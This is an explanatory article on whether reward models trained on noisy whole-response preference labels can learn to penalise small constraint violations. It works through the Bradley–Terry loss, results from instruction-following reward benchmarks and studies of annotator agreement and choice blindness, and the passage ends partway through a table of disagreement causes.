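# Can reward models learn fine-grained constraint violations from noisy preference labels on whole responses?

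## What is a reward model trained on, and what is a fine-grained constraint violation?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgement because people cannot grade every response a training run produces. According to *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), its main uses are supplying the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, in which a language model learns to produce responses that score well), filtering training data, and picking the best of several responses to the same prompt.

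A reward model learns to score responses from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the one they think is better. The two responses and the mark make a preference pair. The mark is a sequence-level label, meaning that it applies to whole responses and doesn't show which part decided the choice. It is not obvious that thousands of such marks, some of them wrong, can teach a model to penalise one forbidden word in an otherwise good answer.

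A prompt might ask for a summary of a news article in exactly three bullet points, without the word "however". The bullet count and the forbidden word are both constraints, meaning requirements stated in the prompt that a response either meets or breaks. Response A meets both with three short, correct, rather flat bullets. Response B also has three bullets, explains more, gives figures that A leaves out, and reads better, but it uses "however" once. This is a fine-grained violation, a breach that occupies a small part of an otherwise good response, here one word in perhaps seventy. A summary in flowing prose would also break a constraint, but an annotator would almost certainly notice.

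Both constraints appear among the 25 types of "verifiable instructions" that Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, collected for their benchmark IFEval. An instruction is verifiable in their sense if a simple deterministic program can check it, unlike "write with a funny tone". This makes the forbidden word a convenient test case. Whether B breaks the rule is a plain fact, so if the user meant the rule, a label that puts B first is an error and not a matter of taste. (A user who added the rule on a whim might well prefer B. In the example the user meant it.)

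### How one label becomes an update

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. The reward model was a language model whose last layer, used to predict the next word, was replaced with one that outputs a single number.

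Training needs a rule that connects scores with labels, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one rejected. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the label:

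$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose an untrained reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 1.5, and the annotator correctly prefers A. The difference $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is −0.5, the model's probability for the label is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$, and the loss is 0.974. The derivative of the loss with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - 1 = -0.622$, so gradient descent increases $d$. If we could update the two scores directly, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 would raise A to 1.31 and lower B to 1.19. A would then score higher than B, and the loss would fall to 0.634.

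If the annotator overlooks the "however" and marks B, the same two scores give $d = 0.5$, a loss of 0.474 and a derivative of −0.378, and the step goes the other way. In general, swapping the chosen and rejected responses multiplies the gradient by $-e^{f}$, where $f$ is the reward gap before the swap (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). The table shows this for the example, where "weight" is the size of the derivative.

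| r(A) − r(B) | Loss if the label is A | Weight towards A | Loss if the label is B | Weight towards B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |

In the bottom row, where the model scores A 2 points above B, a wrong label has about 7.4 times the weight of a right one, because the loss treats the wrong label as a large error.

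In a real network the rewards are not free numbers. They depend on shared parameters $\theta$, and the gradient for one pair, as Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it, is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = (\sigma(d) - 1)\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The label only determines which response is $y_w$. The second factor covers every difference between A and B that the network represents, including length, detail and tone as well as the forbidden word. A label for A is therefore equally consistent with "penalise the forbidden word" and "prefer short summaries". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes the same point with a medical prompt. If a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a caveat, the label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or concision.

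Comparing responses that differ only in the violation, such as B and a copy of B with the "however" edited out, removes the ambiguity but can weaken the training update. Xie and colleagues show that the size of the second factor depends on how far apart the two responses are in the network's final-layer representation. When the responses are nearly identical, their gradients nearly cancel, and the update is weak even if the model ranks the pair wrongly. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, they grouped pairs with almost the same prediction error and found that the gradient still grew with distance. Reasoning pairs, in which a single logical slip can make a solution wrong, were closest together and had the smallest gradients. When Xie and colleagues rescaled each pair's contribution to compensate, accuracy on that category rose by over 5% in some settings. They used backbones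 of two to three billion parameters, and their examples are coding mistakes rather than forbidden words, but the algebra is the same for both. Weak updates from many matched pairs could still add up.

### Ranking, detecting and locating

"Learning the violation" can mean learning to rank A above B by score, to detect from B alone that it breaks the "however" rule, or to locate the word that breaks it. A scalar reward model is directly trained only to rank.

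The reason is that the loss depends only on differences between scores. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged. Scores of 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B therefore fit the labels exactly as well as 9.2 and 8.8, and no particular score separates compliance from violation. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their model's scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, but they used one constant for all prompts, which doesn't set a compliance threshold for any of them. Even a separate threshold for each prompt would not be enough, because the score combines everything the annotators cared about. A low score may come from a dull or false response as easily as from one that breaks a rule.

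A researcher can get some detection out of a ranking model indirectly by scoring B, removing the "however", and scoring it again. If the edited version reliably scores higher when the prompt forbids the word, and not when the prompt allows it, the model is responding to the constraint. But the researcher has to know where the offending word is before running the test.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes "verification" from "ranking". Each prompt has a checklist of constraints, and human annotators or scripts mark whether a response meets each one. One response ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. A therefore beats B, since A passes both checks and B passes one. But the benchmark would probably have excluded this pair, because reviewers removed pairs in which the losing response was better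 in some other respect, such as writing quality, and B is better written. This filter makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the cases where a violation has to outweigh better writing or another such strength.

A program can check directly for a forbidden word, which the reward model is not directly trained to do. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), the report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, describes a reward based on the IFEval checker, which returns true or false for each instruction. The reward is 1 if all are true and 0 otherwise, so A would get 1 and B would get 0, no matter how detailed B's bullets were. A text search would also return the word's position. Catching "however" therefore doesn't require a learned reward model, but the example is useful because the right answer is known, and it can stand in for constraints on tone, audience or content that no simple program can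 check.

Annotators can also judge directly whether a response satisfies a constraint. When evaluating InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers give each response a separate yes-or-no label for whether it satisfied the constraint in the instruction. The reward model's loss has no term for that label.

### Random and systematic errors in the labels

Label noise is random when the probability that a label flips does not depend on the content of the pair. An annotator who hits the wrong key on one pair in ten will rank B above A one time in ten, and will rank gibberish above A just as often.

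Systematic label noise depends on content. An annotator who likes the figures in B and misses the "however" picks B, and the next annotator who reads the same way makes the same mistake. How often this happens depends on the noticing rate $q$, the probability that an annotator sees a given violation and bases their choice on it. If everyone who misses the word picks B, a share $1-q$ of the labels on this pair are wrong, and all the wrong labels favour the richer response.

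*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models how such errors arise. The log odds of a choice equal a default tendency plus the product of the true difference in value and the annotator's attention to it. When attention is close to zero, the choice depends on the default, which may favor whatever is easy to check, such as fluency, length or format. A comparison can therefore be hard either because the responses are close in value or because annotators miss a large difference. If annotators split evenly between A and B, the Bradley–Terry model assigns equal rewards in both cases.

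Xing counts comparisons in which a response "plainly violates an instruction" as easy to judge. That seems right when a summary lacks the required bullets, but a single banned "however" in seventy words is less obvious. Where a given violation falls between these two is an empirical question that the theory doesn't settle.

### What happens to a violation that the score misses

In RLHF as Ouyang and colleagues set it up, the language model writes a whole response, the reward model scores it, and a penalty discourages the language model from drifting from the model it started as. Zhao derives the ideal solution of this problem, in which training multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a normalising constant, where $r$ is the response's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The odds of B against A therefore change by a factor of $e^{(r(B)-r(A))/\beta}$.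 If B scores 0.5 higher than A, as in the untrained model above, and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows how a modest error in the score can cause a large error in behaviour.

The reward model can fail in two ways. If the word doesn't affect the score, B and its edited copy score the same and training leaves the odds between them unchanged, so it neither reduces the violation nor directly encourages it. If the reward model gives rich prose higher scores, and rich prose tends to contain "however", training makes the violation more common. The same is true of picking the highest-scoring of several responses. Neither procedure has a later step that would reveal either failure unless someone adds a separate check.

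*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment close to this situation. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, used an existing reward model to choose the winner of each pair, and tuned the language model on the result. Under IFEval's strict check, the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction fell from 72.5% to 68.0% with the reward model Skywork and to 70.2% with another, ArmoRM. When the researchers instead chose winners by their scores on a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, the share was 72.6%. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points. The ArmoRM drop could easily be chance, but the Skywork drop is harder to dismiss. The share also fell, to 68.9%, when a prompted language model judged the responses without a checklist,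 so the problem is not limited to trained reward models. Both reward models still improved the model's score on InFoBench, a broader test of instruction following, from 78.1 to 82.0 and 83.5.

IFEval also has a loose check, which accepts a response if it passes after a program strips out markdown emphasis or the first or last line. Under that check, the Skywork-tuned model did slightly better than before tuning, at 75.8% against 75.0%. The share of prompts on which it passed only after such stripping rose from 2.5% to 7.8%, so the violations it picked up were mostly very fine-grained, such as stray asterisks or an opening pleasantry.

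## How well do current reward models recognise constraint violations?

The drop on IFEval with the Skywork reward model was measured indirectly, on a language model trained on the reward model's choices. A more direct test is to give a reward model several responses whose compliance people or programs have already checked, and see whether the compliant ones score higher.

On several benchmarks, how well reward models recognise a violation depends heavily on how much of the response it affects. They usually give a lower score to a response that answers the wrong question, but when two responses differ by one broken constraint, most reward models are only somewhat better than chance at picking the response without the violation.

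### Ranking responses by the constraints they meet

The most detailed of these benchmarks is IF-RewardBench, by Wen and colleagues, which has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 language models. The instructions consist of 393 single requests, 202 that follow earlier turns of a conversation, and 247 that come with a system prompt (standing instructions a developer puts before the user's message). The average instruction has 5.4 constraints. Some are as simple as a word count, while others concern tone, persona or narrative perspective.

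For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses, which keeps style and general skill roughly constant. Where no script could check the constraints, two annotators judged each response separately and a third person settled disagreements. The first two agreed on 92% of their judgements. Because the responses met about three quarters of the constraints, two people who mostly answered "yes" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.67.

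One response outranks another only if it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. If one response breaks only the word limit and another breaks only the tone requirement, neither outranks the other and the pair is excluded. Reviewers also removed ambiguous pairs and pairs with large differences in style or quality. They kept 71.2%, leaving 9,145 pairs, or about 11 per instruction. The better response is the longer one in 49% of these pairs, so a reward model gains no advantage by scoring longer responses higher.

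Wen and colleagues measure rankings with Kendall's tau. If $C$ is the number of pairs that a judge orders correctly and $D$ is the number it reverses, then without ties

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A perfect ranking gives 1, coin flips give about 0, and a fully reversed ranking gives −1. A judge that gets 8 of 11 pairs right has a tau of (8 − 3)/11 = 0.45. The variant in the benchmark, tau-b, also allows for ties. If the judge gives equal scores to $T$ of the pairs that the annotators ordered, it becomes

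$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D)(C+D+T)}}$$

so ties pull the value towards zero. A scalar reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, which means that its pairwise accuracy is about $(1+\tau)/2$. A tau of 0.133 corresponds to roughly 57% of pairs. A judge who settled 13% of the pairs by the violation and flipped a coin for the rest would do equally well.

The table shows some of the results. The last three rows are dedicated reward models, and the rows above them are language models prompted to act as judges.

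| Judge | Tau, whole responses | Tau, with checklist | F1 on violated constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | – | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | – | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.513 | 0.572 | 0.660 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.270 | 0.422 | 0.531 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.129 | 0.285 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.054 | 0.238 | 0.335 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.000 | 0.089 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | – | – |
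| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | – | – |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.040 | – | – |

No dedicated reward model reaches a tau of 0.2. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2-8B), gets 57% of pairs right, against about 76% for Gemini-3-Flash on the same task. The three generative reward models tested, which write a verdict in words instead of returning only a number, do no better, with a highest tau of 0.072. By a rough estimate, chance alone would seldom move an average over 842 instructions by more than 0.03 or 0.04, so Skywork-V2-8B does have a slight ability to recognise violations.

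Strong general models beat dedicated reward models, as Wen and colleagues conclude, but some weaker ones do not. Qwen-3-32B only matches Skywork-V2-8B despite having four times as many parameters, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores well below both. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Skywork-V2-8B was made from, has a tau of exactly zero when prompted to compare whole responses. Preference training therefore seems to have improved this ability, though it remains weak.

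Instructions from IHEval lower the averages. They make up about a fifth of the system-prompt instructions, and they often involve a conflict between the system prompt and the user's message in which the system prompt should take precedence. Skywork-V2-8B has a tau of −0.489 on them, so it ranks about three pairs in four the wrong way round. The judges tend to favour the response that obeys the user and disobeys the developer, which means that they pick up an instruction but give it the wrong priority. This is a different problem from overlooking a constraint. Leaving these items out would raise the average for Skywork-V2-8B to about 0.18, still far below the better general models.

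### What a checklist changes

In the benchmark's second task, which scalar reward models can't do, the judge receives the list of constraints and marks whether the response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints marked as met, and tau measures how well these scores agree with the annotators' ordering.

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Suppose a set of responses breaks 25 constraints out of 100. A judge that answers "met" every time is right 75% of the time without finding a single violation. Wen and colleagues therefore report an F1 score for the violated constraints, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's alarms that are real violations) and recall (the share of violations that it catches). It works out as

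$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{violations caught}}{\text{constraints flagged} + \text{actual violations}}$$

Gemini-3-Pro's F1 score for detecting violations is about 0.68. If a set of responses contained 25 violations, a judge would get that score by flagging 25 constraints and being right about 17 of them. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct scores about 0.25, equivalent to flagging 7 constraints and being right about 4. Of the ten open models tested, seven score below 0.4. Their F1 scores for constraints that responses do meet are mostly around 0.85, but answering "met" every time would produce nearly the same score.

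People are also far from perfect. The human baseline came from new annotators who were given the checklist and had nothing else to judge, yet they scored only 0.744 on violations.

Skywork-V2-8B's score of 0.133 and the human score of 0.755 are not directly comparable because they come from different tasks. The reward model ranked whole responses without a checklist, while the humans judged constraints one at a time. Nobody measured how well people rank these responses without the checklist. Results from models that did both tasks suggest how much it helps. Tau rose by 0.06 for Gemini-3-Flash and by 0.18 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the largest gain among the judges in the table. Even if a checklist raised a reward model's tau by 0.18, most of the gap to the human score would remain.

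The comparison between reward models and prompted judges is fairer, because both ranked whole responses, but still not entirely fair. The judges saw two responses side by side and had a prompt that put instruction following first. A reward model scores each response alone, so it might detect a violation and lower the score slightly, but still rank the response higher for a livelier opening paragraph. The reviewers removed pairs with large differences of this kind, but even a small difference can outweigh a tiny penalty.

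Reasoning at length before answering seems to help a model verify a constraint that someone has pointed out, but to help much less when the model has to find the constraints itself. When Wen and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of GLM-4.6, its tau fell from 0.422 to 0.284 with the checklist, but only from 0.270 to 0.253 on whole responses.

Checklist judges do best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and situation constraints, which include playing a persona. They also do worse as the number of constraints grows and when the responses come from stronger language models. A ban on a word leaves no room for interpretation, so violations should be easier to recognise, but they may still be hard to recognise in a good response from a strong model.

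To test how useful these rankings are in practice, Wen and colleagues had judges pick the best of eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. Annotators then measured the share of constraints that each pick met. The picks of the reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, met 81.7% of constraints, compared with 85.4% for Gemini-3-Flash and 79.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Llama's tau was zero, so its score is roughly what random picking would give. Relative to that baseline, Skywork's gain was a little over a third of Gemini's, though a two-point difference is small for 300 instructions.

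### One compliant response among four

Malik and colleagues took a simpler approach in the Precise Instruction Following part of RewardBench 2. They collected 160 real user requests to a chatbot and added one constraint to each, such as answering without the letter "u". Programs checked which responses complied. Each item has one response that meets the constraint and three that break it. The reward model gets the item right if it scores the compliant response highest, so guessing would get 25% of items right.

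All four responses to a prompt come from the same language model, which keeps their quality roughly equal. Malik and colleagues chose this design because it isn't clear in advance whether a poor response that meets the constraint is better than a good one that misses it. For the same reason, they dropped the most severe word-level constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, since compliance ruined the writing. This benchmark, like IF-RewardBench, therefore mostly avoids pairs like A and B, and scores on both benchmarks probably overstate how well reward models would do on such pairs.

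Even so, the scores are low. The June 2025 version of the paper lists 17 trained reward models among its top systems, and all of them score between 35.0% and 45.0% on this part. With 160 prompts, a score of 40% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/160}$, or 3.9 points, so the order of the models within that range means little. The scores are all above chance, though, since guessing would reach 35% only about once in several hundred tries.

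A reward model's best-of-four accuracy is usually lower than its pairwise accuracy because the compliant response has to beat three others instead of one. If the scores of compliant and violating responses follow normal distributions with the same spread, 40% on this test corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 64%. This rough conversion makes the result easier to compare with the other benchmarks.

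The same 17 models score between 77% and 98% on Focus, another part of RewardBench 2 with the same best-of-four format. The rejected responses in Focus answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, so they miss what the user wanted. One of the models, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, scores 97.6% on Focus and 45.0% on precise instructions. Prompted language models were not a reliable alternative at the time. The best of them on precise instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.3%, and GPT-4o scored 33.1%.

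A scalar reward model can now score well above the 45% of mid-2025. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 66.2% for Skywork-V2-8B, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, and 67.8% for a version with extra data. Wen and colleagues measured 64.4% for the first of these models, a difference of three prompts. The best prompted judges are still more than ten points ahead. Gemini-3-Flash reached 79.4% in Wen and colleagues' tests, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reports 81.9% for a judge that scores responses against learned written criteria.

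Oddly, a model that scores 66% on this test has a tau of only 0.133 on IF-RewardBench. By the same rough conversion, 66% in a best-of-four test is a pairwise accuracy of about 83%, compared with 57% on IF-RewardBench. The number and type of constraints are more likely reasons for the gap than long conversations and system prompts, since the tau is still only 0.153 on single requests alone. RewardBench 2 has one constraint per prompt, which a program can always check, while IF-RewardBench averages more than five. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

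### One broken constraint or several

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring the effect of a violation's size, because it sorts pairs of responses by how many constraints the worse one breaks. Its benchmark, IFBench, has 444 pairs. The constraints cover length, format, keywords, content and style, and they appear within the wording of the request instead of in a list at the end. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each instruction. In each pair, the better response meets every constraint and the worse one breaks at least one.

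Six dedicated reward models scored as follows, where chance is 50%:

| Constraints broken by the worse response | Pairs | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 47 | 72.3% | 87.2% |
| Two | 133 | 61.7% | 69.2% |
| One | 264 | 53.8% | 59.8% |

The average in the bottom row is 57%, the same as Skywork-V2-8B's score on IF-RewardBench. The standard error in that row is about 3 points, so the weakest of the six models, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, can't be distinguished from chance. It is also the largest model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B declines most steeply, from 87.2% with three or more violations to 56.1% with one.

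Some of this decline would happen with any imperfect judge, because a response with three violations gives the judge three chances to notice one. But a single violation is not necessarily hard for a checker to find. When Peng and colleagues added a step to the reward model ArmoRM in which GPT-4o mini extracts the constraints and writes code to test them, accuracy on the one-violation pairs rose from 59.5% to 78.0%. ArmoRM's score alone mostly failed to reflect violations that a checker could detect.

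According to the comparison of benchmarks by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o also supplied this benchmark's labels and no human checked them, so some of the labelled violations may not be violations. Such errors would push every judge's score towards 50%, but they can't explain the whole shortfall, since the program-writing system reached 78% on the same labels.

(Another benchmark has the same name. The IFBench in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) measures how often language models satisfy constraints in their own responses, and its scores have nothing to do with reward models.)

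In LLMBar, an older benchmark of 419 pairs with human labels, the worse response typically answers a similar question instead of the one asked. Malik and colleagues modelled their Focus items on its method. In tests by Wen and colleagues, Skywork-V2-8B gets 88.1% on LLMBar's adversarial part but 62.8% on IFBench for reward models. The instruction-following part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) is closer to RewardBench 2. It uses the program-checkable constraints of IFEval, with 32 responses for each of 512 instructions, and scores judges both on pairs and on picking the best response. Its size reduces sampling error, but like RewardBench 2 it leaves out constraints on tone or persona.

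### Scoring above chance without seeing the requirement

A reward model could score 57% or 64% without recognising the constraint if the chosen responses are also better in other ways. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs in which one response satisfies a particular user's wishes and the other is designed to avoid them. Human raters gave the rejected responses about 1.5 out of 5 for meeting those wishes, but between 4.3 and 4.7 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness. The chosen responses got between 4.8 and 5 on every measure.

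In the main test, the reward models receive only the question and the response, without the list of wishes or the user's history, so their input doesn't include the requirement that decides which response is better. Yet the six scalar reward models mostly score between 60% and 72%, and one reaches 75% on one of the three topics. Several score higher here than dedicated reward models do on single violations of a constraint stated in the prompt.

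Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user wants and what people in general like. Their human ratings suggest that helpfulness also contributes, since the rejected responses were rated 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful on average. Either way, a reward model can choose the compliant response because it is better in some other respect. The same could happen on a constraint benchmark. A response that exceeds a word limit may also ramble, and a reward model that penalises rambling would rank the pair correctly without using the limit. As with B and its edited copy, scoring the pair again without the constraint in the prompt would show whether the constraint affected the ranking.

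Reward models do even worse when judging a response on its own. *CompliBench* (2026) covers dialogues in which an assistant must follow a set of guidelines, and uses the reward model's score after each turn to decide whether that turn broke one. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B rarely flagged compliant turns but caught fewer than half of the violations. The much smaller internlm2-1.8b-reward caught up to 96% of the violations but also flagged many compliant turns. No reward model got more than 38% of whole conversations right on any topic. This is unsurprising for scalar models, which aren't trained to set a cut-off between compliance and violation, and it shouldn't count as evidence that they can't rank a compliant response above a violating one.

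### Four explanations for the same low score

A reward model could score B, with its forbidden "however", above A for any of four reasons, and the benchmarks can't distinguish between them because they record only the ranking. Annotators may have missed violations like this one and marked the richer response as better. Their labels may have been correct, but one label per pair gave the model too little information to connect the preference with a single word. The training data may have contained hardly any pairs in which a constraint made the difference. Or the underlying language model may be unable to detect whether a response meets the constraint, in which case better labels might not help.

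*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results for seven reward models of different sizes and families, all trained on the same 26 million pairs. On the precise-instruction part of RewardBench 2, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 40.0%, while the one based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.2%. Since the training data was the same, the underlying model matters. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because the version based on Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as the Llama model, scored only 49.1%.

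Training data also matters, but its effect depends on the base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of preference pairs, separately and together. The reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 31.9% on precise instructions when trained on either set alone and 44.4% when trained on both. Those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 45.0% with one set, 38.1% with the other and 44.4% with both. Each figure is the best of several training runs and has a standard error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences could be noise. Increasing the Llama model from 8 to 70 billion parameters didn't help, as the larger version scored 41.9%.

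None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the labels, because the two data sets differ in their prompts, responses and size as well as in how they were labelled. If one produces a better reward model, it could be because its labels are more accurate or because more of its preferences depend on whether a response meets a constraint.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an F1 of only 0.297 on violations even with the checklist in its prompt, which seems to fit the fourth explanation. But the reward model built on it gets about two thirds of the RewardBench 2 items right, so prompting may well understate what the model can learn to recognise. Measuring how much of the remaining error comes from the labels would require training reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs, and changing only the labels.

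## How noisy are preference labels, and do they record violations?

Researchers can't count the wrong labels in a preference dataset because nobody knows the right answer for most pairs. They instead report agreement, which is how often two people who judge the same pair choose the same response.

### What the agreement figures measure

HH-RLHF is a public dataset from Anthropic with about 160,000 training pairs of conversations between a person and an assistant. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on about 63% of pairs. The contractors who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Another group, who had not taken OpenAI's screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

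Annotators agree less often when the two responses are similar. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes an earlier dataset of paired summaries in which annotators split 11 to 11 on one pair and agreed 22 to 0 on another. Overall agreement was 72%. When researchers labelled the pairs themselves, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest ones, where the same model had written both summaries, and on about 80% of the easiest.

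For two newer datasets, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report a weighted kappa. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. In MultiPref, four annotators compare each pair directly. Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, while this version weights each one by the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

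Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of cases in which one annotator answers $i$ and another answers $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. HelpSteer2 has a kappa of 0.389, so the squared disagreement was 61% of that expected by chance. MultiPref has a kappa of 0.268.

The public release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples with high disagreement. This makes the labels look cleaner, but it may also remove pairs in which only some annotators noticed a violation. Gooding and Mansoor tested how the choice of pairs affects what a reward model learns by training models on 2,000 pairs each. A mixture of agreement levels gave the highest accuracy on held-out labels, ahead of the 2,000 pairs with the most agreement. But the model trained on the pairs with the most agreement was better at recognising summaries that were faithful to their source, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between its scores and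 expert ratings, against 0.35 for the mixture.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of trained in-house experts and hired outsiders at the Chinese company Baichuan. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses, marking the first response as better, the same or worse. They agreed on 70% of pairs and preferred opposite responses on only 4.5%, so most disagreements were over pairs that one group called a tie. Because the annotators had three possible answers, the 70% is not directly comparable with InstructGPT's 72.6%.

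### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that two annotators each choose the wrong response with probability $e$, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

On this assumption, InstructGPT's 72.6% corresponds to an error rate of 16%, and HH-RLHF's 63% to an error rate of 25%. Wu infers only 10 to 15% noise from the same 63%, but doesn't show the calculation. If errors are independent, that range would mean Anthropic's researchers were wrong about a third of the time.

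Labelers' errors about constraints are unlikely to be independent, because B's richer bullets attract everyone who misses its "however". The table shows the results if every labeler who notices the word chooses A and the rest choose B.

| Annotators who notice, and so labels that are right | Two annotators agree | Majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 3% |
| 30% | 58% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
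| 70% | 58% | 78% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% |

Annotators can therefore agree 82% of the time whether 90% of their labels are right or only 10% are. Majority voting, a common remedy for noisy labels, makes the labels less accurate if fewer than half of the annotators notice the violation.

Discussion may work better than voting. In the summary dataset, taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%, while researchers who discussed the pairs reached about 95%. In a discussion, an annotator who has noticed the "however" can point it out to two others who would otherwise outvote them. Some of that agreement may come from people deferring to a confident colleague.

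Testing a reward model on held-out labels doesn't show whether it detects violations that labellers overlooked. OpenAI's reward models for InstructGPT correctly predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of choices by new labellers, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other. But if the labellers overlooked a violation, a reward model that also ignored it would not score any lower on this test.

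### Choice blindness

Wu tested how well annotators keep track of their choices. Fifty paid participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of short responses from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected response and asked the participant why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected response under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

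Participants didn't object in 182 of the 200 swapped trials (91%). Psychologists call this choice blindness, and an earlier experiment with photographs of faces found a similar rate, 87%. One of Wu's participants chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

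The 91% overstates how much people had forgotten, because only an explicit objection counted as detection. In 69 of the swapped trials, the participant's reason fitted the response they had really chosen and not the one on the screen. In 42 it fitted the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either. (Language models did this sorting, and Wu then checked it by hand.)

The experiment shows that many annotators don't pay enough attention to their choice to notice and object when it is reversed a moment later. It doesn't show that the original choice was careless or wrong. The swap happened after they chose, when only one response was on the screen, so participants had to rely on memory. Someone could notice the "however" in B, correctly choose A, and still fail to object when the page showed B. Ordinary labelling records the choice when the annotator clicks, so 91% is not an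 error rate for labels. Wu also excluded pairs of nearly identical responses, so the experiment can't show how people judge a one-word difference.

In the same experiment, the participants' choices matched the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The pairs were short and specially selected, so the figure may not hold for the whole dataset, and we can't tell from it whether the participants or the original annotators were wrong.

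### Errors and differences of opinion

Some disagreements involve no error. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs on which annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers then examined samples of them and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often several for one pair.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
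|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
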